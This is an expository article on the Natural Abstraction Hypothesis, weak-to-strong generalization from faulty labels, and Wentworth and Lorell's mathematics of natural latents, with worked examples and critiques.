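# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis and Learning Intended Concepts from Weak Supervision

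## Why labelled examples leave the intended concept open

The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is a conjecture from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the hypothesis, some concepts, such as "tree", summarize the world well and compactly, and many different learners, human and artificial, arrive at roughly the same ones. The hypothesis is appealing partly because it might explain an odd fact about models that learn from faulty teaching.

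Suppose a company wants software that flags abusive messages. It pays people to label ten thousand messages as abusive or acceptable, then trains a model on these *labels*. The company wants the model to learn abusiveness, which is the *intended concept*. Now suppose the labellers don't know the current slang and mark every slang insult as acceptable. The *labeller's rule* is the rule that would reproduce their labels, including the systematic mistakes. Here it is something like "abusive, unless the insult is slang". The intended concept disagrees with the labels on slang insults. Strong models trained on faulty labels quite often end up more accurate than the labels, even though training adjusts a model to match its labels and so should reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

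### Many rules fit the same examples

Even perfect labels can leave the intended concept open. If a stranger with whom you share no language points at a power outlet and then at another one, you will assume the stranger means power outlets. But the gestures also fit "places to keep a screwdriver away from", which covers both outlets and many other things. You chose the first reading because you already had the concept of a power outlet, whereas you would have had to build the screwdriver concept on the spot. Someone who grew up without electricity could watch the same two gestures and conclude that the stranger means "little faces on the wall". The examples therefore did little beyond picking out one of the concepts you already had.

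Concepts differ in *salience*, which is how readily a learner uses a concept it already has when a few examples point to it. Anyone who reads the phrase "head or thumb, but no other body part" has that concept, but they would never guess it first from a few examples.

Philosophers studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate "gavagai", a word that speakers of an unknown language apply to rabbits. It might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at those. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) shows that a word can be learned even if it has infinitely many candidate meanings, contrary to a common reading of Quine's example. The paper models an ideal learner who hears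 a word repeatedly and each time rules out every meaning that did not come to mind on that occasion. This learner can identify the word's meaning in finite time, even with infinitely many candidates at each hearing, as long as every wrong meaning sometimes fails to come to mind and the learner has at least a very weak ranking of meanings by plausibility. Rabbit parts are a harder case because they are present whenever the rabbit is, so the learner can never rule them out this way and has to find "rabbit" the likelier meaning from the start.

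Saul Kripke's version of the problem, which he drew from Wittgenstein, uses arithmetic. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past uses of "plus" fit addition, but they fit equally well a function Kripke named "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Those past uses therefore don't settle whether the person should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. One more worked example, showing that the answer is 125, would rule out quus, but a similar function with a higher threshold would still fit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models. The training data correspond to the person's past sums, and a good score on new test questions only adds to the finite record. Kripke's own solution was that a community keeps correcting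 its members, but Barman and colleagues point out that a benchmark checks a model only against a fixed set of past judgments.

Kripke was asking what makes 125 the *correct* answer. For the puzzle about faulty labels it is enough to know which answer a learner will in fact give, and that is an easier question, because real learners are so lopsided. A child who hears an adult call Max, a passing Dalmatian, a "dog" could conclude that the word covers all spotted things, or all dogs except Labradors, or dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Two- and three-year-olds do very well at avoiding such conclusions. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this with probabilities. In their account the learner scores each candidate rule by how plausible it was beforehand and by how well it predicts the examples:

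P(rule | labels) ∝ P(labels | rule) × P(rule)

When several rules predict the labels equally well, the first factor on the right is the same for all of them, so only the *prior*, P(rule), distinguishes them. In the outlet example, your prior for "power outlet" was far higher than your prior for the screwdriver rule.

### Where a model's prior concepts come from

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings called weights. Developers usually train it in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict its data. For a language model, this means guessing the next word in an enormous body of text. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. Nobody labels the data at this stage. In the second stage, *fine-tuning*, developers adjust the weights further using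 a much smaller set of examples for a particular job. The ten thousand marked messages would be used in fine-tuning, after the model has already processed far more quarrels, insults and apologies than any labeller will read in a lifetime.

Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers. These numbers are the network's *internal representation* of the input. A *feature* is a property of the input that can be read from these numbers in some simple way. For example, one number might rise whenever a text is angry. More often, the property corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many of the numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that concepts take this form. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that many methods for inspecting and steering models rely on this assumption.

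A good predictor may not have a simple internal feature for a concept like "tree". The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It would predict the forest very well and would in some sense contain everything there is to know about trees, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree". Wentworth (2020) observes in *Alignment By Default* that networks trained only to predict do have such features, and that "tree" can be the activity of one neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons.

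The standard tool for finding a feature is the *linear probe*. A researcher freezes the network, records its internal numbers for a set of labelled examples, and fits a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the probe does well on new examples, the information was present in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it. A probe also learns from labelled examples, and those examples can also leave the intended concept open. For example, a probe for shape fitted on red objects may make errors on blue ones. *How are linear representations learned?* relates the size of those errors to how similar the direction for shape is in the two colours.

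The hope for fine-tuning is that pretraining has already produced a feature for abusiveness. The model would then not have to learn what abuse is from the labels, which would only need to connect the existing feature to the output, as the stranger's pointing connected to a concept you already had. But a model pretrained on human writing may also have features for what a hurried, middle-aged labeller would let through, and those would fit the labels better.

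### Random slips and systematic mistakes

How much better the fit is, and how much that matters, depends on the pattern of the mistakes. An error is *random* when nothing about the example predicts it, as when the labeller's finger slips. An error is *systematic* when some rule would predict it, as with the slang. The blog essay *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) compares a model that learns correctly despite its teacher's errors to a student with a textbook full of typos. The student considers only grammatical readings, cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But if the textbook gave the same wrong date for a battle in every chapter, the student would learn the wrong date.

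In a hypothetical set of 100 labels, ten are wrong. A learner that favours the intended concept must treat those ten as errors. If errors occur one time in ten, the probability of exactly these labels is 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about one in 130 trillion. A rule that reproduces every label gives them probability 1. Its likelihood is therefore about 130 trillion times higher, and only a very low prior can keep the learner from preferring it.

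When the errors are random, the prior does keep the learner from preferring the rule that reproduces every label. That rule is the intended concept plus a list of ten exceptions, and there are about 17 trillion equally likely ways to pick ten exceptions out of 100. Dividing the prior among all those lists cancels nearly all of the rule's advantage from fitting the labels better, and the rest disappears once the learner accounts for not knowing the number of exceptions in advance. The list also would not help classify a 101st message. When the errors are systematic, the labeller's rule needs only one extra clause, "unless it is slang". Even a learner that initially considered this rule a million times less plausible than the intended concept alone would end up preferring it by 130 million to one.

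More data makes this problem worse. If the mistakes are random, the intended concept will match about 90% of any new labels from the same people, and no rule can be expected to do better. If the mistakes are systematic, the labellers' rule will match 100% of the new labels and the intended concept still only 90%. Testing the model on labels it has not seen, the usual safeguard in machine learning, would then pick the wrong rule unless the test labels came from somebody who knew the slang.

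Whether a mistake counts as random depends partly on who is learning. A labeller's errors may follow a definite pattern, but they are effectively noise to a model that has no features to express it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) stress this point in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and found that sets of labels with identical accuracy led to very different results depending on which examples were mislabelled. Wentworth expresses a similar hope in *Alignment By Default*. He argues that any process for collecting data on what people want is a proxy for what they want, but that if the data are noisy enough, they may be consistent with both the proxy and what people actually want.

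### Weak supervision and how to score it

*Weak supervision* means training a model on labels from a source less accurate than the model could be. The source might be tired people, a crude rule of thumb, or another model. The premise is that imperfect learning signals can still be useful (*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, 2025). *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a term from Burns and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, is when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that this research area has between two and twenty full-time researchers.

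Their procedure needs three models. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label fresh examples; this is the supervisor. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. Then they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do with good teaching, and its accuracy is the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

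performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half, of the gap. A student scores 0 if it matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model, and below 0 if it does worse than its supervisor.

The measure needs correct labels for the ceiling, so nobody can compute it for tasks that have none. It also exaggerates small gains when the supervisor and ceiling are close together. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling at 80% also give a half. Nor does the measure show what the student has learned. In the invented case, the supervisor makes 40 mistakes in every 100 answers and the student makes 30. On yes-or-no questions, the student might have repeated 30 of the supervisor's mistakes and added none, in which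 case the two agree on 90 answers out of 100. Or it might have repeated 15 and made 15 of its own, in which case they agree on only 60. Both students recover half the gap, but the first looks like a slightly imperfect copy of its supervisor, and the second like a model that learned something else and is not very good at it.

A common explanation of the successes is that the student has better internal representations than its supervisor. *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on training models to check reasoning in biology, describes the phenomenon this way. This is probably right, but better representations could also help the student learn the supervisor's mistakes, so the explanation still needs a reason why the student would favour the intended concept over the labeller's rule. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis offers a possible reason. If most capable learners share the intended concept, teacher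 and student would both already have it, but they would not already share the teacher's particular mistakes. Even if the hypothesis is true, though, it may not be why students trained on faulty labels succeed.

Developers now steer their models largely by having people rate the output, which works only while the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of code too complicated for any rater to judge. Flawed ratings could still steer such a model if it learns what its raters meant, but if it learns their mistakes, more ratings of the same kind will only reinforce those mistakes.

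## What the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis claims

A model can learn what its raters meant only if it has, or can form, the concepts they had in mind. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is a reason to expect that it will. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away from it.
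- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

These claims can fail separately. The world might allow compact summaries that people don't use, or people might use them while machines learn different ones. Wentworth thinks that only real-world tests can show whether abstractability and human-compatibility hold, but he hopes to prove theorems about convergence.

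In the 2021 essay, Wentworth writes that the summaries are "exactly" the high-level concepts people typically use. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a short outline of the idea, he claims this only for most human concepts. The weaker version is easier to believe, but it could be true even if the concept a labeller wants to teach is an exception.

### Information that matters far away

A complete description of a gas in a sealed box would give the position and velocity of every molecule. But each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gave the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. An error of a billionth of a metre that doubles each time will exceed 13 centimetres after 27 collisions, and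 a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Very soon, the only facts that still help to predict the gas are those that collisions cannot change, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box.

A metal gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. You can work out how fast the gear is turning from any small patch of it, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. Such information is *redundant*, meaning that many separate parts of the system carry it. The exact velocity of a single atom is not redundant, because you can't work it out from a patch on the other side of the gear.

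Someone across the field from a tree may care about its height and species, which affect where the shade falls and when the leaves drop. The path of one molecule of sap makes no difference to them. "Far away" can also mean "in another tree of the same species". If somebody cuts down an oak, you can still learn most of what there is to know about oaks from a different one. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of dogs, where anyone who thinks of dogs as a kind of thing wants to keep what is true of many dogs separate from the details of any particular dog.

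Wentworth pictures a system inside a series of nested shells, and defines "far away" as many shells out rather than as a physical distance. Anything inside a shell can affect the outside only through the shell, and the shells can extend through time as well as space. Different series of shells may give different summaries. Filan's example was a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other broadcasting the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the summary of the house then depends on the direction, and said that he also had versions of the theory without shells, which involve looking for information shared across a large region.

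If little information travels far, different learners should end up tracking the same things. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a cat chasing a mouse. The movements of single hairs in the cat's fur are no use to the mouse, because noise wipes out their effects before they reach it. The mouse does need to know the cat's position and direction, and so would a robot trying not to step on the cat, even though the robot has a very different goal.

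Wentworth himself pointed out a gap in this argument to Filan. A system could encrypt its inputs, process data that looks like noise, and decrypt the results. It could behave well without containing anything you would recognize as a concept, so good performance alone doesn't force learners to share concepts. Wentworth expects the pressure toward shared concepts to come from the way learners develop, because evolution and training favour solutions that still work after small changes to the data or to the learner's internal settings.

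### Two hypotheses under one name

Chan and colleagues separate two ideas that people often conflate. The *Universality Hypothesis* is that many learners arrive at similar concepts. The *Redundant Information Hypothesis* is a mathematical account of those concepts, in which each one depends only on redundant information, such as the speed of the gear.

Either claim could be true without the other. Mathematical concepts seem as natural as any, and mathematicians everywhere share them. Yet Wentworth concedes that his framework, which relies on probabilities, does not handle them. The framework could also describe gases and gears correctly while some AI systems use different concepts.

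The Universality Hypothesis has four parts in Chan and colleagues' account:

- Learners all draw on one fairly small stock of information, though each may use a different part of it. Some track a gear's speed and others its mass, but none track the jiggling of one particular atom.
- The stock divides into roughly separate concepts, with few intermediate cases.
- General-purpose learners, such as people, can acquire any of these concepts.
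- Humans and machine learning models are both among the learners that use them.

It is unclear exactly which other learners belong on the list. Wentworth's working answer is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include evolved brains and neural networks trained by many small adjustments.

Children learn words quickly, which is evidence that humans, at least, share a small stock of concepts. A million bits can encode 2^1,000,000 different images, and a learner with no preferences among the possible meanings of "apple" would need a label for every one of them. Wentworth notes that babies need only one or two labels. But a baby's brain is much like that of the adult teaching it, so this is weak evidence about whether learners with a different design would share the same concepts.

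The Redundant Information Hypothesis would be trivial if most information were redundant, so it includes the claim that most is not. Chan and colleagues report Wentworth's explanation that things directly affect only their neighbours, so information must pass through many steps to travel far. Noise degrades it at each step, and chaos speeds up the loss. Information that ends up in many places must therefore have been passed along almost without error. Wentworth told them that he was less confident in his precise definitions of redundancy than in most of the other claims.

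### Hard cases

The concept "head or thumb, but no other body part" is easy to state, but hardly anyone has ever needed it. If you examine a head, you learn something about other heads, but very little about the next "head or thumb", which may well be a thumb. The combined category contains no shared information beyond what "head" and "thumb" already provide separately. Filan mentioned a more extreme example from philosophy, a single "object" made of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and Wentworth's hat.

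However, if a large insurer decided to cover only injuries to the head or thumb, that category would affect thousands of claims, and learning it would help predict them. Chan and colleagues accept that things people make, such as cars, can be natural abstractions, and the same reasoning seems to apply to rules people make. This is a problem for the hope that models will ignore labellers' mistakes. If enough labellers let slang insults through, "what labellers let through" also becomes a useful summary of part of the world.

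Mixtures pose a different problem. A learner might track only the sum of a gear's speed and its temperature. It could not distinguish a gear turning 100 times a minute at 40 degrees from one turning 90 times a minute at 50 degrees. Chan and colleagues point out that speed and temperature could be weighted in any proportion, which gives a continuous range of possible concepts. Redundancy does not rule these out, because any patch of the gear that reveals both quantities also reveals their sum. A learner that tracked both the sum and the difference would lose no information, since it could calculate the speed and temperature from them.

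Speed and temperature still seem better than the mixtures, plausibly because they matter in different places. A gear's speed determines the speed of the next gear, while its temperature affects the surrounding oil. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) reports that his more recent mathematics can to some extent use such differences to divide a summary into particular parts. When Chan and colleagues reviewed the theory in 2023, none of its theorems showed that natural abstractions are separate from each other.

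The hypothesis is about what learners *can* acquire. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, will not have the concept, but they can learn it from very few examples. Chan and colleagues expect the same of any general-purpose learner and any natural abstraction, except that a large AI system might track some things in more detail than a human brain can handle. Limiting the claim to what learners can acquire is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any missing concept to missing experience. A convincing counterexample would be a capable learner that had seen plenty of snow, had some use for the concept, and still could not learn it from a handful of examples.

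People also describe the same thing in more or less detail. *Can Nomenclature for the Body be Explained by Embodiment Theories?* tests what many people believe, that hands, arms, feet and legs are natural parts because we can see where one ends and the next begins. If they are right, different languages should have separate words for these parts with matching meanings, but Russian commonly uses one word, *ruka*, for both the hand and the arm. The natural abstraction hypothesis can allow for different levels of detail as long as the options are clearly distinct. For example, you could reasonably describe a scatter plot with two rows of three clumps as six clumps, two rows or three columns, but there is no sensible description halfway between six clumps and two rows.

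Colours are harder to fit in, because the spectrum runs smoothly from blue to green with no obvious place for a boundary. *Convergence of abstractions* contrasts concepts that people tend to share, such as "cat" and "pain", with disputes about whether a colour is blue or green and how "freedom" applies to a given situation. Separateness is much more believable for cats than for colours. This is a concern for a company that wants to detect abusive messages, because "abusive" seems closer to a disputed concept like "freedom" than to a shared one like "cat".

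### Whether naturalness comes in degrees

A concept can have vague edges and still be well defined. Filan asked Wentworth about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that you can describe the average fish and how fish vary precisely without drawing a sharp line around the cluster. A whale is at the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals. Thinking of it as a fish helps if you are interested in its body shape, but biologists more often care about its metabolism and genome, and for those it helps much more to think of it as a mammal. Wentworth would take a concept to be truly unnatural if people who use the word kept confusing one another because no two of them meant quite the same thing.

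Vague edges are therefore not much of a threat. A bigger problem is that usefulness at a distance also comes in degrees. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but Chan and colleagues observe that in another galaxy it is lost in the noise. They ask whether the world has clearly separate levels of description or whether each level blends into the next. If the levels are separate, "natural" can be a useful yes-or-no label even though the underlying quantity is a matter of degree, much as "mountain" is. If they blend together, two learners working at slightly different scales could end up with slightly different concepts of everything.

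### Natural kinds, circuits and rival sets of concepts

In philosophy, a *natural kind* is a category that corresponds to a real division in the world rather than just a human convention. Gold is a standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether natural kinds exist and whether artefacts such as cars could be among them. The Universality Hypothesis resembles the view that natural kinds exist, but it adds a prediction about learners. A natural abstraction has to be something that many learners would pick up, which is not required of a natural kind.

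Researchers who look inside neural networks also have a universality hypothesis. In the version that Chan and colleagues attribute to the researcher Chris Olah, separately trained networks develop the same *circuits*, the connected parts that compute a feature. This hypothesis is about how networks compute concepts, so if two networks both had the concept of a tree but computed it in quite different ways, that would be evidence against universal circuits but not against the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis.

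A weaker relative of the hypothesis is that the world supports several useful sets of concepts and that no single set is the natural one. For example, traditional Pacific navigators crossed long stretches of ocean by treating the canoe as stationary and imagining a reference island moving past under the stars. European navigators plotted a moving ship on a fixed chart seen from above. Both systems worked, but people used to charts had great difficulty understanding the Pacific system.

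Chan and colleagues give a similar example from physics, in which two particles on a line are either both to the left of a central point or both to the right of it. If you describe the particles by their positions, they share redundant information, because knowing where one is tells you something about the other. You could equally well describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, and then the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions. Every definition of natural abstraction that Chan and colleagues reviewed depends on which variables you start with. They think there might be one intuitively right choice in many practical cases, but they call this "extremely speculative". The evidence so far that natural abstractions are useful is much stronger than the evidence that they are unique.

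The claim that concepts are "useful" might be nearly enough for learning from faulty labels. If a model knows several sets of concepts, including the labeller's, the labels only have to pick out that set. But there are then more candidates to rule out, which may include concepts similar to the intended one that agree with it on every example the labeller thought to include.

### The world or the learner

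*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that learners come to share a concept when they face similar data and similar pressures, and that they may stop agreeing when their design or training changes. It compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but look alike because they all had to move quickly through water. Squid live in the same water but look very different because they have no backbone. Similarly, an image classifier that agrees with people about ordinary photographs may mistake an apple for a toaster after changes to the image that people barely notice. Classifiers that must give the same answer at several resolutions make more human-like mistakes.

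Most of the evidence that models converge fits this account as well as it fits Wentworth's. If all the models learned from photographs and text that humans produced, their agreement may reflect humans more than the world. One reader replied to the essay that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every learner needs to predict well and has limited time and memory. The two hypotheses differ little in practice if those two pressures are enough to produce the same concepts, but they differ a lot if learners also need similar senses or human data. The difference may not matter much for present-day language models, which do learn from human data, but it would matter for a system that learned mainly from its own experiments.

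### The coarse-graining objection

The gas in the box is the standard example of a natural abstraction, and some critics argue that even there an observer has to make choices. Their main example is entropy, a central quantity in the physics of heat. In Ludwig Boltzmann's definition,

S = k log W

W is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a given large-scale description of the gas, and k is a constant. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so infinitely many arrangements fit. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells. This is called *coarse-graining*, and the laws of motion don't determine how to do it. Entropy calculated from the exact probability of every arrangement never changes. It increases only when somebody chooses a coarse-grained description. Critics say that if a person's choice plays a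 part even in physics, we can't find natural abstractions simply by observing the world.

The best reply is to look at which facts about the gas still help with prediction after many collisions. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that energy, particle count and volume are the only such facts, whether the predictor is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Changing the size of the cells does not affect this. Halving every cell adds the same constant to the entropy of every state of the gas, so the differences between states stay the same. Grouping the arrangements in a stranger way, such as lumping high and low energies together, makes predictions worse.

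The reply assumes that every observer starts with some uncertainty. Filan asked why anyone should be uncertain about anything if the world is deterministic. Wentworth answered that an observer is a small part of the world. The atoms that make up Filan cannot record both their own state and the state of everything else, which means that many different arrangements of the gas will leave him in the same state of mind.

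That seems right, but the best summary also depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. For a while after someone opens a window, for example, draughts also help to predict the air in a room. Once the observer has chosen a timescale, physics determines the best summary, which is the same for everyone who makes that choice. So natural abstractions can be objective, but only relative to a purpose, and learners will converge only if their purposes are similar. A gas is also about the easiest case, because its energy is conserved and no comparable law applies to "chair" or "abusive".

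### What the hypothesis does not assert

The hypothesis doesn't imply anything about a model's goals. A model may fully understand what its raters mean by "abusive" but have no tendency to act on that understanding, just as a historian can understand a medieval code of honour without living by it.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that a concept is easy to find inside a model. The theory measures amounts of information, which may reveal little about the form that information takes. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with an example from cryptography. Some functions scramble a message in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo, so the result contains all the information in the original but nobody can read it. Wentworth likewise says that his mathematics reveals much more about which information learners need to pass around than about how they represent it. A linear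 probe might therefore fail to find "abusive" in a model that has all the information needed to recognize abuse. Fine-tuning could fail for the same reason, since ten thousand labels can connect a concept to the output only if the model represents it in a form that small changes to its weights can reach.

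## The mathematics of natural latents

Wentworth's mathematics began with the party game Telephone, in which people in a row whisper a message from one to the next. He models the physical world in the same way. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room only by passing through many layers of air, each of which adds noise. His *Telephone Theorem* describes what information can persist through many such steps.

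### Information along a chain

The original message is M₀, and the later versions are M₁, M₂ and so on. They form a *Markov chain* if each version depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it. *Mutual information*, written I(M₀; Mₙ), is the number of bits you learn about the original from seeing the nth version. One bit is what you learn from seeing the result of a fair coin toss.

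Suppose the message consists of two random yes-or-no answers. Each person passes on the first answer perfectly but flips the second 10% of the time. After one whisper, the second answer carries 0.53 bits of information about the original. After ten whispers, it matches the original only 55% of the time and carries less than 0.01 bits, while the first answer still carries a full bit.

The same thing happens in any Markov chain. Mutual information with the original never rises along the chain, because nobody can know more about the original than the previous person passed on. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and the later steps conserve almost all the information that is left.

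Leon Lang, one of Chan's co-authors, worked out what a lossless step requires in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. Suppose the step from M₁ to M₂ loses nothing about M₀. Someone who heard both versions would then have the same beliefs about the original as someone who heard only M₂. They would also have the same beliefs as someone who heard only M₁, because in a Markov chain M₂ gets everything it has from M₁. So the two people who heard one version each must agree with each other:

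P(M₀ | M₁) = P(M₀ | M₂)

You can calculate each side from a single message, and the results always match. Wentworth calls this kind of match a *deterministic constraint*. In the whispering example, the matching quantity is the first answer.

In a long chain, the match only has to become exact in the limit. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. You cut two new pieces to the same length, throw the old one away, and repeat this with each new piece. If a typical cut is off by a millimetre, no string is a perfect copy of its parent. But the errors partly cancel in the average, and they cancel better as the number of strings grows. The average length of a generation therefore typically stays within about a millimetre of the original, however many generations you cut.

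The theorem does not guarantee that the surviving summary is small. The summary is the whole set of probabilities P(M₀ | Mₙ), which may be as complicated as the original message. A chain that copied everything perfectly would also satisfy the theorem. Wentworth once described the claim that distant information has a small summary as "basically proven", but Chan and colleagues objected that the theorem does not address the summary's size. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that there would be few conserved quantities.

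The theorem also requires someone to arrange the world into a chain. Wentworth's next definition, which Chan and colleagues describe, avoids this by *resampling*. Suppose we have the states of many patches of a gear. We erase one patch and redraw it at random from the possibilities that the other patches allow, then repeat this with other patches. The gear's speed is preserved because it can always be inferred from the remaining patches, but information about the jiggling of a particular atom is lost. This definition counts information as redundant if it is present in just two places, which is a weak requirement because listing every variable twice would make all the information redundant.

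### Two agents with different latents

In September 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell published *Natural Latents*, a paper about translating between different models of the same world. A *latent variable*, or *latent*, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observed data. For example, a loaded die's bias explains why some faces come up more often, but you only see the rolls.

The paper considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict two observables, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to the observables but may explain them with completely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that her latent is a function of his. If it is, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of hers.

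The paper does assume that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the observables. This is called *mediation*:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

If you know the latent Λ, learning X₁ won't help you predict X₂. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second roll from the first.

The other important condition is *redundancy*, here in the strict sense that you can read the latent off either observable alone:

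Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. For example, suppose two artists start with copies of the same random green lines, and each adds purple lines of their own at random. The green lines are a natural latent between the two finished pictures. You can see them in both, and once you know them, you can't learn anything about one artist's purple lines from the other's. The whole first picture also mediates, since it includes the green lines, but you can't reconstruct it from the second picture. A single green line is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the pictures still share the other green lines.

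Real systems rarely meet either condition perfectly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short, in bits. For mediation they use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average number of extra bits you need to record data if you design your code for the wrong probabilities. The "wrong" probabilities here are the ones that would hold if the latent explained the whole connection:

mediation error = D( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) )

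With two observables, this equals the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ when you already know the latent. For redundancy they use *conditional entropy*, written H(Λ | X₁), which is the average uncertainty about the latent that remains once you know X₁:

redundancy error = the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂)

### Why translation requires a natural latent

The paper's first theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant latent. You can calculate Λ′ from either observable alone, X₁ or X₂. Once you know Λ, the observables are independent, so the two calculations are too. But they always give the same answer, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So once you know Λ, only one value of Λ′ is possible.

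The approximate version limits how uncertain Λ′ can be:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant latent. If two agents use natural latents for the same observables, each agent's latent determines the other's, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in Fahrenheit and vice versa.

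Alice can therefore guarantee a translation by using a natural latent, since Bob's latent mediates and so must determine hers. The paper's second theorem states that this is the only way to guarantee one. Bob might use X₁ as his latent, which is allowed because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once it is known. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so to guarantee a translation, her latent must be a function of each variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

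Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether a concept is likely to outlast their current theory. If the current theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a later theory fully explains the connection between them, then a natural latent of the current theory will be a function of the later theory's latents.

The theorem guarantees only that Bob has enough information to work out the green lines. He doesn't need to have a separate idea of them. The guarantee also applies in only one direction. If Bob has memorized the whole first picture, he has the green lines, but Alice can't reconstruct his latent from them.

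### Two batches of coin flips

*Natural Latents* works through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and writes down the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same.

The bias is a perfect mediator between the batches, so the mediation error is zero. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median. Given only the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first median is 0.058 bits. This is small because a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and in those cases the uncertainty is close to a full bit.

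According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. This bound is loose because the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. Tracking the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The example illustrates the theorem, but the median is not a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and the median doesn't explain this because it shows only that most flips were heads. The two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median accounts for about one of them. The exact bias explains the whole connection, but no batch is enough to determine it exactly. If Carol rounded the bias to the nearest 10%, the rounded value would explain more than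 the median does, but the two batches would give different rounded values more often than different medians.

### When a natural latent exists

A gas at a steady temperature is again the best physical example. If two chunks of the gas are far enough apart, collisions will have scrambled any detailed connection between them. Each chunk contains so many molecules that you can estimate the temperature very precisely from either one, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of the other. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

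Many systems have no exact natural latent. For two observables, one exists only if some quantity can always be determined from either observable alone and accounts for all of their mutual information. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and let X₂ be a copy of the result that is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination of the two can occur, so the only quantity you can always determine from either one is a constant, which accounts for none of their mutual information. Allowing approximation doesn't help much. A constant leaves all 0.53 bits of mutual information unexplained, and if you use X₁ itself as the latent, someone who sees only X₂ still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

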